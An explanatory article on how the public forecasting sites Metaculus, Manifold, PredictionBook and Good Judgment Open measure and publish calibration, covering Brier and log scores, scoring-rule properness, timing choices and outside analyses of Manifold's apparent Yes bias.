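# Public calibration track records of Metaculus, Manifold, PredictionBook and Good Judgment Open

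## What a calibration curve and an accuracy score measure

Metaculus, Manifold, PredictionBook and Good Judgment Open are websites where members of the public assign probabilities to future events, such as the result of an election or the date of a scientific advance. Once a question *resolves*, meaning that someone has officially settled it, anyone can compare the outcome with the probabilities people gave beforehand. Many such comparisons make up a track record. People most often check a track record for *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them happen.

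The four sites gather forecasts in different ways. Metaculus asks users for probabilities and combines them into the Community Prediction, a public median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana. Users write the questions and buy shares in the answers, and the current price implies a probability. Whoever creates a market also decides how it resolves, according to the launch announcement, *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*.

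PredictionBook was a personal log. *Track your calibration* (Yudkowsky, 2009) recommended it to readers of the forum LessWrong as a way to check their own probabilities against events. In a GitHub thread that adam-binks (2023) opened, PredictionBook's maintainer proposed making the site read-only, and the owner archived the code in January 2024. Good Judgment Open is a public contest with accuracy scores and leaderboards. According to PollyVote's *Crowd forecasting*, it extends the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting study funded by a US intelligence research agency.

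### Drawing the curve

A *calibration curve*, or reliability diagram, plots how often events happened against the probability that forecasters gave them. It is drawn from resolved yes/no questions with one forecast each, sorted by forecast into bins of 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. Each point plots the share of a bin's questions that resolved Yes against the bin's average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Points consistently below the diagonal indicate a *Yes bias*, a tendency to give events probabilities that are too high. Overconfidence puts points above the diagonal at the low end and below it at the high end. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an early table of this kind, which sorts 85 forecasts of rain into five bins. Rain followed only about half of the forecasts between 80% and 100%.

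The person drawing a calibration curve chooses the bins, and that choice can change the curve considerably. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one summer's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three drastically different curves. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins automatically, with the single constraint that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

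Chance also moves the points on the curve. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster has made 20 independent forecasts of 80%. The standard deviation of the observed frequency is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. About 95% of cases usually fall within two standard deviations, so an observed frequency anywhere between 62% and 98% is unremarkable. With 500 forecasts in the bin, two standard deviations is less than 4 points. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw bands around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray by chance. They warn that the bands assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases. That assumption often fails on forecasting sites because twenty questions about one election can all go wrong together, in which case they provide much less information than twenty separate events would.

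A site-wide calibration curve can also hide errors that cancel out. If forecasts on sport run ten points too high and those on politics ten points too low, the pooled points may sit exactly on the diagonal. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, warns that pooling dissimilar cases masks variations in performance. It recommends splitting the sample into similar groups, provided each is large enough to give reliable results.

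### The Brier score and the log score

Comparing forecasters takes a number. The commonest is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of Yes on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the question resolved Yes and 0 if it resolved No. A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who always gives the correct answer 100% scores 0, one who always gives the wrong answer 100% scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave double the modern score for a yes/no question. Some tournaments still use the doubled scale, so two published scores may not be directly comparable.

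The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

$$\text{Log score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i, \qquad q_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if Yes} \\ 1-p_i & \text{if No} \end{cases}$$

A higher log score is better, with 0 as the maximum, and always saying 50% scores −0.69. The log score penalizes confident errors far more than the Brier score does. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, which is one reason Metaculus only accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. The site's Baseline and Peer scores are rescaled versions of the log score.

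Both scores are *proper scoring rules*: a forecaster gets the best score on average only by stating their true belief. (*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls this "strictly proper" and uses "proper" for a wider class in which another forecast may tie with the honest one.) Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the right answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of 17% averages 0.72 but a forecast of 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the exaggerated one.

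For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If an event has probability $p$ and the forecaster says $f$, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is out of the forecaster's hands, and the second vanishes only when $f = p$.

In the same equation, being ten points off adds only 0.01 to the expected score, a difference that luck can easily outweigh. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers a forecaster who is ten points off on every event when each has a true probability of 50%. That forecaster still has a 16% chance over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400, of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. For two real forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by about ten points, MacKay would want a gap of more than 0.02 over 100 questions before concluding that one is better, and many leaderboard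 places are decided by smaller gaps.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose 42 of 100 questions resolve Yes. Forecaster A says 42% every time. Forecaster B says 90% on 40 questions, of which 36 happen, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, since A's curve is a single point on the diagonal and B's is two. But A gives every question the same forecast, while B's forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not, which is called *discrimination*. Forecaster C sorts the questions exactly as B does but says 99% and 1%.

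| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Log score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% on everything | 0.244 | −0.68 | 0 |
| B | 90% or 10% | 0.090 | −0.33 | 0.63 |
| C | 99% or 1% | 0.098 | −0.47 | 0.60 |

C is badly overconfident, since events it forecasts at 99% happen only 90% of the time. It still does much better than the perfectly calibrated A on both scores. Brier wrote in 1950 that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are.

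Statisticians split the Brier score into parts that keep these qualities separate:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

The uncertainty term depends only on the *base rate*, the share of questions in the set that resolve Yes. With a base rate of 42%, it is 0.42 × 0.58, or 0.244, which is also A's score. B's score is 0.154 lower because of discrimination. C gets the same reduction for discrimination, but miscalibration adds 0.008 to its score.

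Brier scores from different question sets are not directly comparable because of the uncertainty term. On a set where only one question in ten resolves Yes, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, exactly the same as B, without any insight into individual questions. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Individual averages have a related weakness. The Alignment Forum post *Scoring Rules* points out that someone may have a better average only because they forecast on easier questions.

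The *Brier skill score* attempts to correct for this. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the score from always forecasting the base rate, so 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 means perfect. B's is 1 − 0.090/0.244, or 0.63. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) shows why the reference point matters. It tested six language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them only the text of each question. On the later questions, the smallest model scored 0.234, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50% but worse than the 0.216 from always forecasting the base rate.

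The correction is limited because nobody knows the base rate of a question set until the questions resolve, so the reference forecaster has the benefit of hindsight. The skill score is also not quite proper, although Gneiting and Raftery report that the gain from shading one's forecasts becomes negligible as the number of independent questions grows. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments whose events have different frequencies. Dividing by the base-rate score also changes the size of the penalty for a given error.

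*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) introduced the *Brier Index* for ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters. The index is meant only to make Brier scores easier to read. It is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so always saying 50% gives 50% and perfect foresight gives 100%. A scores 50.6% and B 70%. B is on the right side of 50% on 90 questions out of 100, so the index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right.

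The index is not strictly proper on a single question, as a reader pointed out under the post, although Kučinskas and colleagues say it is because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. On one question, the index is 1 minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so someone who believes 80% has an expected score of 68% if they forecast 80%, and 80% if they forecast 100%. This incentive to exaggerate fades over many questions, because the average Brier score settles near its expected value and taking the square root then causes little distortion. The index does no harm as a way of displaying a long record, but using it to pay people question by question would encourage them to exaggerate.

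### When forecasts change before the outcome

The discussion so far has assumed one forecast per question. On Metaculus, Manifold and Good Judgment Open, a question can stay open for months while its probability changes, so whoever scores the forecasts has to decide which probability to use.

A coin flip shows how the Brier score depends on when a forecast is scored. A faultless forecaster gives 50% before the flip and 100% or 0% once the coin has landed. Suppose the question is open equally long before and after the flip. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 if the site scores the forecast before the flip, 0 if it scores the last forecast, and 0.125 if it averages the score over the question's life. All three figures are legitimate. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a post on the EA Forum, uses the average under the label "all times", meaning the expected score at a random moment.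 Scoring forecasts just before resolution makes everyone look better, because much of the news is out by then.

It is a mistake to average the probabilities before sorting them into bins. The coin's average forecast is 75% whenever it lands heads and 25% whenever it lands tails. Events plotted at 75% therefore always happen and events plotted at 25% never do, which makes the forecaster look badly underconfident despite being perfectly calibrated at every moment. The average includes information from after the flip, and nobody ever stated it as a forecast. Averaging first also makes the Brier score misleadingly good, at 0.0625 instead of 0.125. The comparison site calibration.city has plotted curves using a time-weighted probability of this sort. A sound curve uses the forecast at a fixed moment, such as the midpoint of the question's life, or enters the forecasts from many moments separately.

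Averaging scores over time requires care when a question can resolve early. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the deadline. If the average covered only the days before resolution, forecasters could improve their scores by starting near 100% and coming down later, because the early days would make up much of the average only if the landing happened soon. Metaculus therefore also includes the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close in the average, with a score of zero.

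The score is also harder to split into calibration and discrimination when questions cover different topics. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the standard formulas suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, with every forecast counting equally. Their data came from a US intelligence tournament in which four forecasting systems updated their probabilities daily on 76 questions, open for 118 days on average. The organisers averaged the daily scores within each question and then across questions so that long questions would not dominate, which meant that individual forecasts did not count equally. With Merkle and Hartman's adapted formulas, the system with the best discrimination also had the worst calibration and the worst overall score.

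Their other difficulty is with the base rate itself. Unlike the share of days with rain, the share of Yes answers across questions on wars, share prices and epidemics depends partly on how people worded the questions. "Will the government fall?" and "Will the government survive?" are the same question with opposite answers. In the earlier example, one question in ten resolves Yes and the forecaster always says 10%, for a skill score of 0. If we reword a random half of the questions into their opposites and change those forecasts to 90%, the Brier score stays at 0.09, but the base rate becomes about 50%, the reference score rises to 0.25, and the skill score rises to 0.64. Merkle and Hartman's method averages over many random relabellings, which gives every forecaster on the same questions a common base rate, though they acknowledge that it is artificial.

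## What each site publishes about its own record

Metaculus and Manifold each publish a calibration curve for the whole site. PredictionBook drew one for each user, and Good Judgment Open gives its users accuracy scores. The sites also differ in which forecasts they count, when they score them and who settles the questions.

| Site | Main public record | Forecasts that count | Moment of scoring | Who settles questions |
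|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Site-wide curve and average scores | The site's combined forecasts | Visitor's choice | Administrators |
| Manifold | Site-wide curve and Brier score | A sample of trades | The moment of each trade | Usually the market's creator |
| PredictionBook | Curve for each user | The user's own | When the user entered them | Any user |
| Good Judgment Open | Individual scores and leaderboards | The user's own | Every day, then averaged | Administrators |

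### Metaculus

The track record page on Metaculus shows a calibration curve and average scores for the site's combined forecasts. Since early 2018, visitors have been able to filter the questions by date and category. Metaculus' *Track record improvements*, which announced the filters, illustrated their usefulness with cryptocurrency questions, on which both of the site's aggregates had Brier scores above 0.24, barely better than always forecasting 50%. The same update added a histogram of scores, which helps show whether a mediocre average comes from many mediocre forecasts or a few very bad ones.

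Most Metaculus visitors see the Community Prediction, a median that includes each user's latest forecast until they change or withdraw it. Metaculus leaves bots out by default and hides the median when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts do not sway later ones. Withdrawing a forecast changes the median from then on, but not its history. In a group of related questions, such as one for each candidate in an election, the medians need not add up to 100%. If they add up to 120% and exactly one candidate can win, the forecasts are 20 points too high in total. Each candidate counts as a separate question.

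The second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, gives more weight to users with better past performance and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. Its advantage over the simple median has varied. In early 2018 Metaculus reported that the aggregate's Brier score over the previous six months was 33% lower than the community's. For questions that resolved in 2021, the two scores were 0.107 and 0.108. Metaculus deprecated this aggregate in November 2024 and now shows it only in a separate tool, the Aggregation Explorer. In 2023 the track record page also offered "postdictions", the forecasts the site's then-current algorithm would have made if it had existed when each question closed. Nobody could have consulted these at the time, so they test the algorithm rather than record actual forecasts.

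The "evaluated at" setting changes the headline score most. An analysis on the EA Forum, using data from 13 March 2023, gave Metaculus's Community Prediction an overall Brier score of 0.126. A reader who filtered the track record page for roughly the same period found 0.092. The scores differed because the page by default scored each forecast when its question resolved, whereas the analyst had chosen the "all times" average. With that option and the same cut-off date, the page also gave 0.126.

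The reader wondered whether the default score, 0.092, was cherry-picked. It does make the site look better than the score one month before resolution, which was 0.112 on a somewhat smaller set of questions, since some had not been open that long. The default score is the wrong one to rely on when consulting a question that is still open. The analyst also calculated a score of 0.151 directly from downloaded forecasts, and thought it was higher mainly because the download left out grouped questions. All three scores describe the same aggregate in the same month.

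Metaculus' more recent public statements are less precise. *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the Community Prediction as well calibrated, with events forecast at 70% happening roughly 70% of the time, but doesn't give the number of questions, the time at which forecasts were scored or a Brier score. It also reports that the Community Prediction placed in the 99.5th percentile of the 2023 ACX prediction tournament and the 97.7th percentile in 2024. These percentiles measure accuracy relative to the other entrants, not calibration.

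Only Metaculus administrators can resolve public questions. They use "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear and, since April 2023, "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question was flawed. One question asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. Its author did not know that Facebook had already done so when the question opened, and the question resolved as ambiguous. Neither kind of question is scored. It is fair not to penalize forecasters for bad wording, but this limits the record to questions that were worded well enough to resolve. Metaculus acknowledges that good questions about the more distant future are harder to write, so long-range questions are probably excluded more often.

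### Scores for Metaculus users

Users get their own track record pages, along with two scores that took over from the old Metaculus points in late 2023. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. For a yes/no question the formula is

$$\text{Baseline score} = 100 \times (\log_2 q + 1)$$

where $q$ is the probability the user gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. For a forecast of 80%, the two possible results are

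$$\text{Yes: } 100 \times (\log_2 0.8 + 1) = +68$$

$$\text{No: } 100 \times (\log_2 0.2 + 1) = -132$$

If the event really has an 80% chance, the forecaster's expected score is 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132, or +28. In the same example from Metaculus, raising the forecast to 90% cuts the expected score to +21, and raising it to 99% cuts it to −34.

The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a user's log score and each other user's on the same question. Suppose three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the event happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −1.61, which give Peer scores of +84, +41 and −124. Before rounding, Peer scores on a question always sum to zero. A positive Peer score therefore shows that someone did better than the other participants on average, but they may all have been badly calibrated.

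Metaculus averages both scores over the time a question is scheduled to be open. In its example, a user ignores a five-day question on the first day, forecasts 40% on the second and 70% on the third, does nothing on the fourth, and moves to 80% on the fifth. The question resolves Yes, so the daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. The fourth day scores the same as the third because a forecast stands until the user changes it. The first day counts as zero, so anyone who expects to beat chance has a reason to start early.

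The days after an early resolution also count as zero, as in the Moon-landing example. This rule often annoys people who were right. If a question scheduled for 100 days resolves Yes on day 10, someone who said 80% throughout gets about +7 instead of +68. Metaculus justifies the rule by treating each day as a separate question whose weight has to be fixed in advance.

According to *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*, Baseline Accuracy is the sum of a user's Baseline scores across many questions, and the leaderboard is meant to recognize people who forecast a lot. A user can therefore rank high with a low average. Someone who averages +10 on 500 questions finishes ahead of someone who averages +30 on 100. This is a reasonable way to reward contributions to the site, but the ranking is a poor guide to who forecasts most accurately.

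### Manifold

Manifold builds its curve from trades. Manifold's *Calibration* sets out the method, which has four steps:

1. Every hour, the site samples 2% of all past trades on resolved yes/no questions with 15 or more traders.
2. It takes the average of the probabilities at the start and end of each trade. A purchase that moves a market from 40% to 50% counts as a forecast of 45%.
3. It groups trades with similar probabilities.
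4. It plots the share of each group's trades that were on markets that resolved Yes.

Manifold's calibration page showed a Brier score of 0.174 from about 90,000 trades in January 2026, and 0.173 from 91,000 in March. At a sampling rate of about 2%, the March figure implies a pool of roughly 4.5 million trades. These trades cover far fewer independent events. A market with 5,000 trades supplies about 100 points to the sample, all with the same outcome, while a market with 50 trades supplies about one. Error bands that assume independent forecasts would therefore make the calibration curve look much more certain than it is.

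Manifold warns that weighting by trades may understate its accuracy, since other traders usually correct a large mistake immediately. For example, a market might sit at 20% for a month before someone pushes it to 80%. A second trader brings it back to 20% a minute later, and the market resolves No. Each trade has an average probability of 50%, so each gets a Brier score of 0.25. A visitor who looked at a random moment would almost certainly have seen 20%, which scores 0.04.

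The caveat is correct, but trade-weighting can also make a market look better calibrated than it is. If news of the result leaks and hundreds of people trade between 95% and 99% in the final hour, those trades count for far more than the weeks when the price stood at 50% and nobody knew the answer. Without a time-weighted curve for the same markets, readers can't tell which effect is larger.

Manifold's chart also leaves out markets with fewer than 15 traders. Manifold reports that its calibration stops improving between 10 and 20 traders, which suggests that the smallest markets are less well calibrated than those on the chart. Small markets are common because anyone can create one. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* excluded markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, and even these loose filters removed about a third of the total. The published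 curve may therefore not apply to a question with five traders. Creators can also settle their own markets, so the curve reflects their judgement as well as the traders'.

In December 2025 the page also had a guide to its Brier score, in which Manifold called anything between 0.1 and 0.2 "very good". Whether a score in that range is good depends on the base rate. If 20% of questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who always says 20% scores 0.16. The guide was no longer on the page by January 2026.

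In a short description that appeared below individual markets in April 2025, Manifold claimed that its forecasts were on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Because nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, the claim makes sense only for groups of forecasts, for example as the average distance between the points on the calibration curve and the diagonal. That reading is compatible with a Brier score of 0.174. If every group were exactly 4 points off, miscalibration would add only 0.04², or 0.0016, to the score. Nearly all of the 0.174 comes from how uncertain the outcomes were and how well the traders told them apart. The average distance also doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, so it could hide a bias toward Yes, which outside analysts have looked for on Manifold.

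The page's case studies are weaker evidence than its chart. One describes a market that put the chance of a felony conviction for Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, at 5–10% a month before any news of fraud. The market may have been ahead of the press, but a single event that happens after a 5–10% forecast is not by itself a sign of good calibration, and Manifold chose the example after it knew the result.

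### PredictionBook

PredictionBook graphed calibration for individual users, on a scale from 50% to 100%. The site converted forecasts below 50% into forecasts of the opposite outcome, so 10% for an event became 90% against it. This puts more forecasts into each bin, which helps someone who has made only a few dozen. It also makes overconfidence easy to see, since an overconfident user's points fall below the diagonal at every level.

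Folding the graph can hide a bias toward Yes. Suppose a user gives 100 events a 10% chance and another 100 events a 90% chance. None of the first group happens, and 80 of the second do. On an ordinary curve, both groups fall ten percentage points below the diagonal, which shows that the user gives events too much probability. On the folded graph, the first group becomes 100 correct forecasts at 90% and the second becomes 80 correct out of 100. Together they make 180 correct out of 200, or exactly 90%, so the user appears perfectly calibrated.

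Any PredictionBook user could judge whether a prediction had come true. This suited a personal log, since no administrator could check the many entries about private matters, but it left the site without a single standard for settling questions. Users also chose which predictions to record. When Yudkowsky introduced the site in October 2009, he expected the main difficulties to be thinking of good short-term predictions and continuing to track them when the results were discouraging. If people who did badly gave up sooner, the longest records would come disproportionately from users who did well.

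He hoped that users would challenge one another to put disputed predictions on the record. He gave the example of forecasting attendance at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which an acquaintance had done better than he had. Recording both sides of a disagreement gives two people scores on the same question, which a private list of predictions cannot do. PredictionBook's users were eventually directed to Fatebook, a newer tool for tracking predictions.

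### Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open uses Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, on which always saying 50% on yes/no questions scores 0.5. The formula adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, so it also works for questions with more than two. If a forecaster gives three candidates 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first one wins, the score is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.26. An equal split among three answers scores 0.67 whichever one is correct, so a user's average depends partly on how many answers their questions had.

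When the answers have a natural order, such as price ranges, the site uses a variant that gives credit for near misses. It splits the ranges at each boundary, scores each split as a yes/no question and averages the results. If there are three ranges and the price ends in the top one, a forecaster who was certain of the middle range scores 1, and a forecaster who was certain of the bottom range scores 2. The ordinary formula would give both of them 2.

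The site scores users every day from their first forecast on a question and averages the daily scores. It also reports a relative Brier score, which is the user's average minus the crowd's median score over the same days, multiplied by the share of the question's days on which the user had an active forecast. If a user averages 0.20 against a crowd median of 0.30 and had an active forecast on half the days, the relative score is (0.20 − 0.30) × 0.5, or −0.05. A negative score means the user did better than the crowd median. Unlike the raw average, the relative score accounts for some questions being harder than others.

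Neither number measures whether events given a 70% chance happened 70% of the time. Each is an average that mixes calibration with discrimination, so drawing a calibration curve requires the individual forecasts and their outcomes, not just every user's scores. Results for the professional Superforecasters whom the company Good Judgment employs don't show how well calibrated the public site is, because the company selects them for their accuracy and the site is open to everyone.

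The scores have problems even as a way to rank people. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, written by a user, reviews the site's metrics and concludes that essentially every way of keeping score distorts behaviour, is easy to game or is hard to interpret. Any score that compares users with each other, including Metaculus' Peer score, can be gamed with puppet accounts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a forecaster who uses many such accounts to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered herself, which improves her relative standing but makes the crowd's forecast worse.

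Their more serious criticism is that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule is not proper. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with correct beliefs can sometimes get a better expected score by entering a much higher probability than they believe. CSET-Foretell and other sites that run on Cultivate Labs software use the same rule.

Averaging over only the days before a question resolves is enough to create an incentive of this kind. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen within two months, and the chance is 20% in the first month and, if it has not happened by then, 20% in the second. The honest forecast at the start is 36%. If the event happens in the first month, the question closes and the first month's forecast makes up the whole average. In every other case it makes up only half. Using the simple Brier score and one forecast $f$ for the first month, the part of the expected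 score that depends on $f$ is

$$0.2(1-f)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.16)(1-f)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.64)f^2$$

The first two terms cover an event in the first and second months, and the third covers no event. The expression is smallest when $f$ is about 47%, so the forecaster does best by overstating the probability by 11 points. The distortion grows with the length of the question. Over twelve months with a 10% chance in each, the honest opening forecast is 72% and the best-scoring one is 91%. Doubling the Brier scale changes neither result. Fixing each month's weight in advance, as Metaculus does, would remove the incentive.

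## What outside analyses and matched comparisons found

Anyone can download Manifold's markets, so outsiders can check them for a Yes bias. In August 2026, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* covered a scrape of all the site's yes/no markets that had resolved Yes or No, except those that lasted less than seven days or had fewer than three traders. Prices were about 8 percentage points too high three days after a market opened, 6 points too high halfway to resolution, and 1 point too high three days before resolution. Three days after opening, the entire calibration curve was below the diagonal.

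The post also gives Brier skill scores by topic:

| Topic | Markets | Resolved Yes | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Personal goals | 1,719 | 46% | 0.055 | 0.169 | 0.433 |
| New Year's resolutions for 2024 | 6,082 | 16% | −0.277 | 0.144 | 0.746 |

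On AI markets, always forecasting the base rate would have given a Brier score of 0.22, while the market prices scored about 0.18, 0.15 and 0.08 at the three moments. Results varied a lot within the field, with early skill scores of 0.305 for markets tagged "chatgpt" and 0.109 for those tagged "ai-safety".

Markets with very little trading did only slightly better than the base rate. Skill rose with trading volume, mostly over the first 1,000 mana, and stopped rising at around 10,000. A commenter suggested that entertaining questions attract more trades and are also harder to predict.

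Markets that took a year to resolve had essentially no skill three days after opening. Three days before resolution, long-lived markets had more skill than short ones, which puzzled the author. The choice of when to measure skill probably explains part of this. The early and late prices are almost two years apart in a two-year market, but only one day apart in a seven-day market, so the seven-day market's two scores can hardly differ.

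Another commenter found a more serious problem. The filters relied on how long each market lasted and how many traders it ended up with, which nobody knew when the prices were set. This can make calibrated prices look biased, because many questions, like the Moon-landing one, can resolve early only as Yes. Suppose 100 markets stand at 30% on the third day and 30 of them eventually resolve Yes, so the prices are calibrated. If 10 of those 30 resolve within the first week, dropping every market that lasted less than a week leaves 20 Yes resolutions out of 90, or 22%, and the prices look 8 points too high.

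The author tried to redo the analysis using scheduled closing dates, but found that Manifold overwrites the date when a market resolves early. After further attempts, the author said the post would return to draft status. No corrected version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the figures are provisional.

The markets on New Year's resolutions may account for much of the bias. Their early prices had a Brier score of 0.174, which is 0.038 worse than the 0.136 from always forecasting their base rate. Discrimination can only improve a Brier score, so miscalibration must have added at least 0.038. The square root of 0.038 is 0.19, so these early prices were typically off by 19 points or more. If these markets made up a tenth of the sample and their prices were 20 points too high, they would add 2 points to the average bias. The author suspected an effect of this kind but did not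 redraw the curve without these markets.

### Why Manifold's prices might run too high

One proposed cause is that traders earn little by correcting a low price that is still too high. Someone who bets No at a price of 5% risks 95 mana to win 5, and at 1% they risk 99 to win 1. The mana is also tied up until the market resolves. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) describes a Manifold market that gave a wrestler with no political experience a 9% chance of becoming US president. A bet of 1,000 mana, a new user's entire allowance, would have lowered the price only to 2% and made a profit of 35 mana after two and a half years. The post proposed small interest-free loans for use in a single market. Manifold later lent mana to traders but had stopped by 2024.

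This explanation is plausible for individual long shots, but it doesn't fit the whole curve. Raising a price from 95% to 99% pays as badly as lowering one from 5% to 1%, so prices should be too high near 0% and too low near 100%. The early prices in the scrape were instead too high throughout. Polymarket, where traders use real money, does show a two-sided pattern. According to *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), shares bought there for 4 to 45 cents paid out up to 6 points less often than their prices implied, and shares bought for 50 cents or more paid out up to 7 points more often. According to the paper, bettors who misjudge probabilities would produce the same pattern.

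People who bet for fun could push prices in one direction. Astral Codex Ten asked Manifold's users which of six proposed book reviews would get more than 125 likes. Only 44% of the blog's earlier book reviews had done so, yet every proposed book was trading above 44%. The blogger guessed that readers were buying Yes to vote for books they wanted him to review, and that nobody bothered to bet against them. Doubts about whoever settles a market can also distort its price. In early 2022 one market gave Donald Trump a 17% chance of being president the following month, apparently because some traders didn't trust its creator to resolve it honestly. Both explanations are guesses based on a few markets.

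*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) examined Manifold markets that users open about their own goals, such as finishing a draft by Friday or going to the gym three times in a week. It found that these markets overestimate how often people achieve their goals, even though the creator controls the outcome, usually reports it and can trade on it. Other traders apparently give people too much credit for their intentions.

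Opening prices may be another cause. In the scrape, early prices clustered around 50%, although only about 36% of Manifold's markets resolve Yes. If many markets open near 50% and few people trade them in the first days, their prices will start too high and fall only gradually. That would fit a bias that shrinks over time, but the post includes no test of this explanation.

Thin trading lets errors from other causes last, though it doesn't by itself favour Yes. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports that Manifold hosted well over 2,000 markets in August 2024, compared with 504 on Polymarket. Manifold had around 10,000 active users when the paper's experiment began. Lightly traded markets in the scrape had low skill, which is consistent with errors lasting where trading is thin, but the kinds of question that attract little trading could also explain it.

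A defender of Manifold argued in 2024 that the site's all-time calibration curve hides later improvement. On calibration.city, the midpoint curve for markets since July 2023 looked good. The defender's own time-weighted calculation showed only noise for recent months but reproduced the old bias when run on all past data. Time-weighting can mislead, as the coin-flip example showed, but the midpoint curve doesn't have that flaw. The 2026 scrape can't be used to test for improvement because it pooled all years. The New Year's resolution markets for 2024 suggest that any improvement was uneven.

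### Comparing sites on the same questions

The defender was answering a critic who had compared Metaculus's site-wide Brier score of 0.111 with Manifold's 0.168. The comparison is misleading, mainly because Metaculus vets its questions and Manifold does not, but also because the two sites score forecasts at different moments. The defender also objected that the critic had used the calibration graph for the Metaculus Prediction, which users could not see while questions were open. The critic replied that Manifold already leaves its least-traded markets out of its score.

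The site calibration.city collects markets from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, and lets visitors choose how to bin and weight them. Its developer, wasabipesto, similarly wrote in *Calibration City* that it is unfair to rank the platforms by the results, because some automatically create dozens of markets a day on the future value of a number, while others ask fewer and more uncertain questions. Scoring two sites on the same questions over the same period removes this problem. It also makes hindsight less of a concern, because a flaw in the choice of questions or dates affects both sites.

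In early 2023 a Metaculus employee, who disclosed the connection, compared the two sites on 64 yes/no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. The analysis averaged each site's scores over the time when both versions were open. Metaculus's Community Prediction had a mean Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.107 for Manifold, and did better on 48 of the 64 questions. The analyst also drew 100,000 random samples from the 64 questions, with repeats allowed, and Metaculus had the better average in every one.

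The gap of 0.023 is less than half the gap between the site-wide scores. Even so, the comparison has several weaknesses:

- The bot's operator had picked the questions by personal preference, with an emphasis on effective altruism and the war in Ukraine.
- Many of the Ukraine questions were likely to go right or wrong together, so the statistical tests overstate how certain the result is.
- Metaculus had far more forecasters on these questions. Some of the Manifold markets probably had fewer than ten traders, and some prices went stale.
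- All the questions came from Metaculus, so they suited the interests of its users.

The result is good evidence that the Metaculus forecasts were more accurate on these questions at that time. It doesn't show whether polls are generally better than markets, or whether the gap would remain if both sites had equally large crowds. The analyst leaned slightly towards thinking it would remain, but called this mere intuition.

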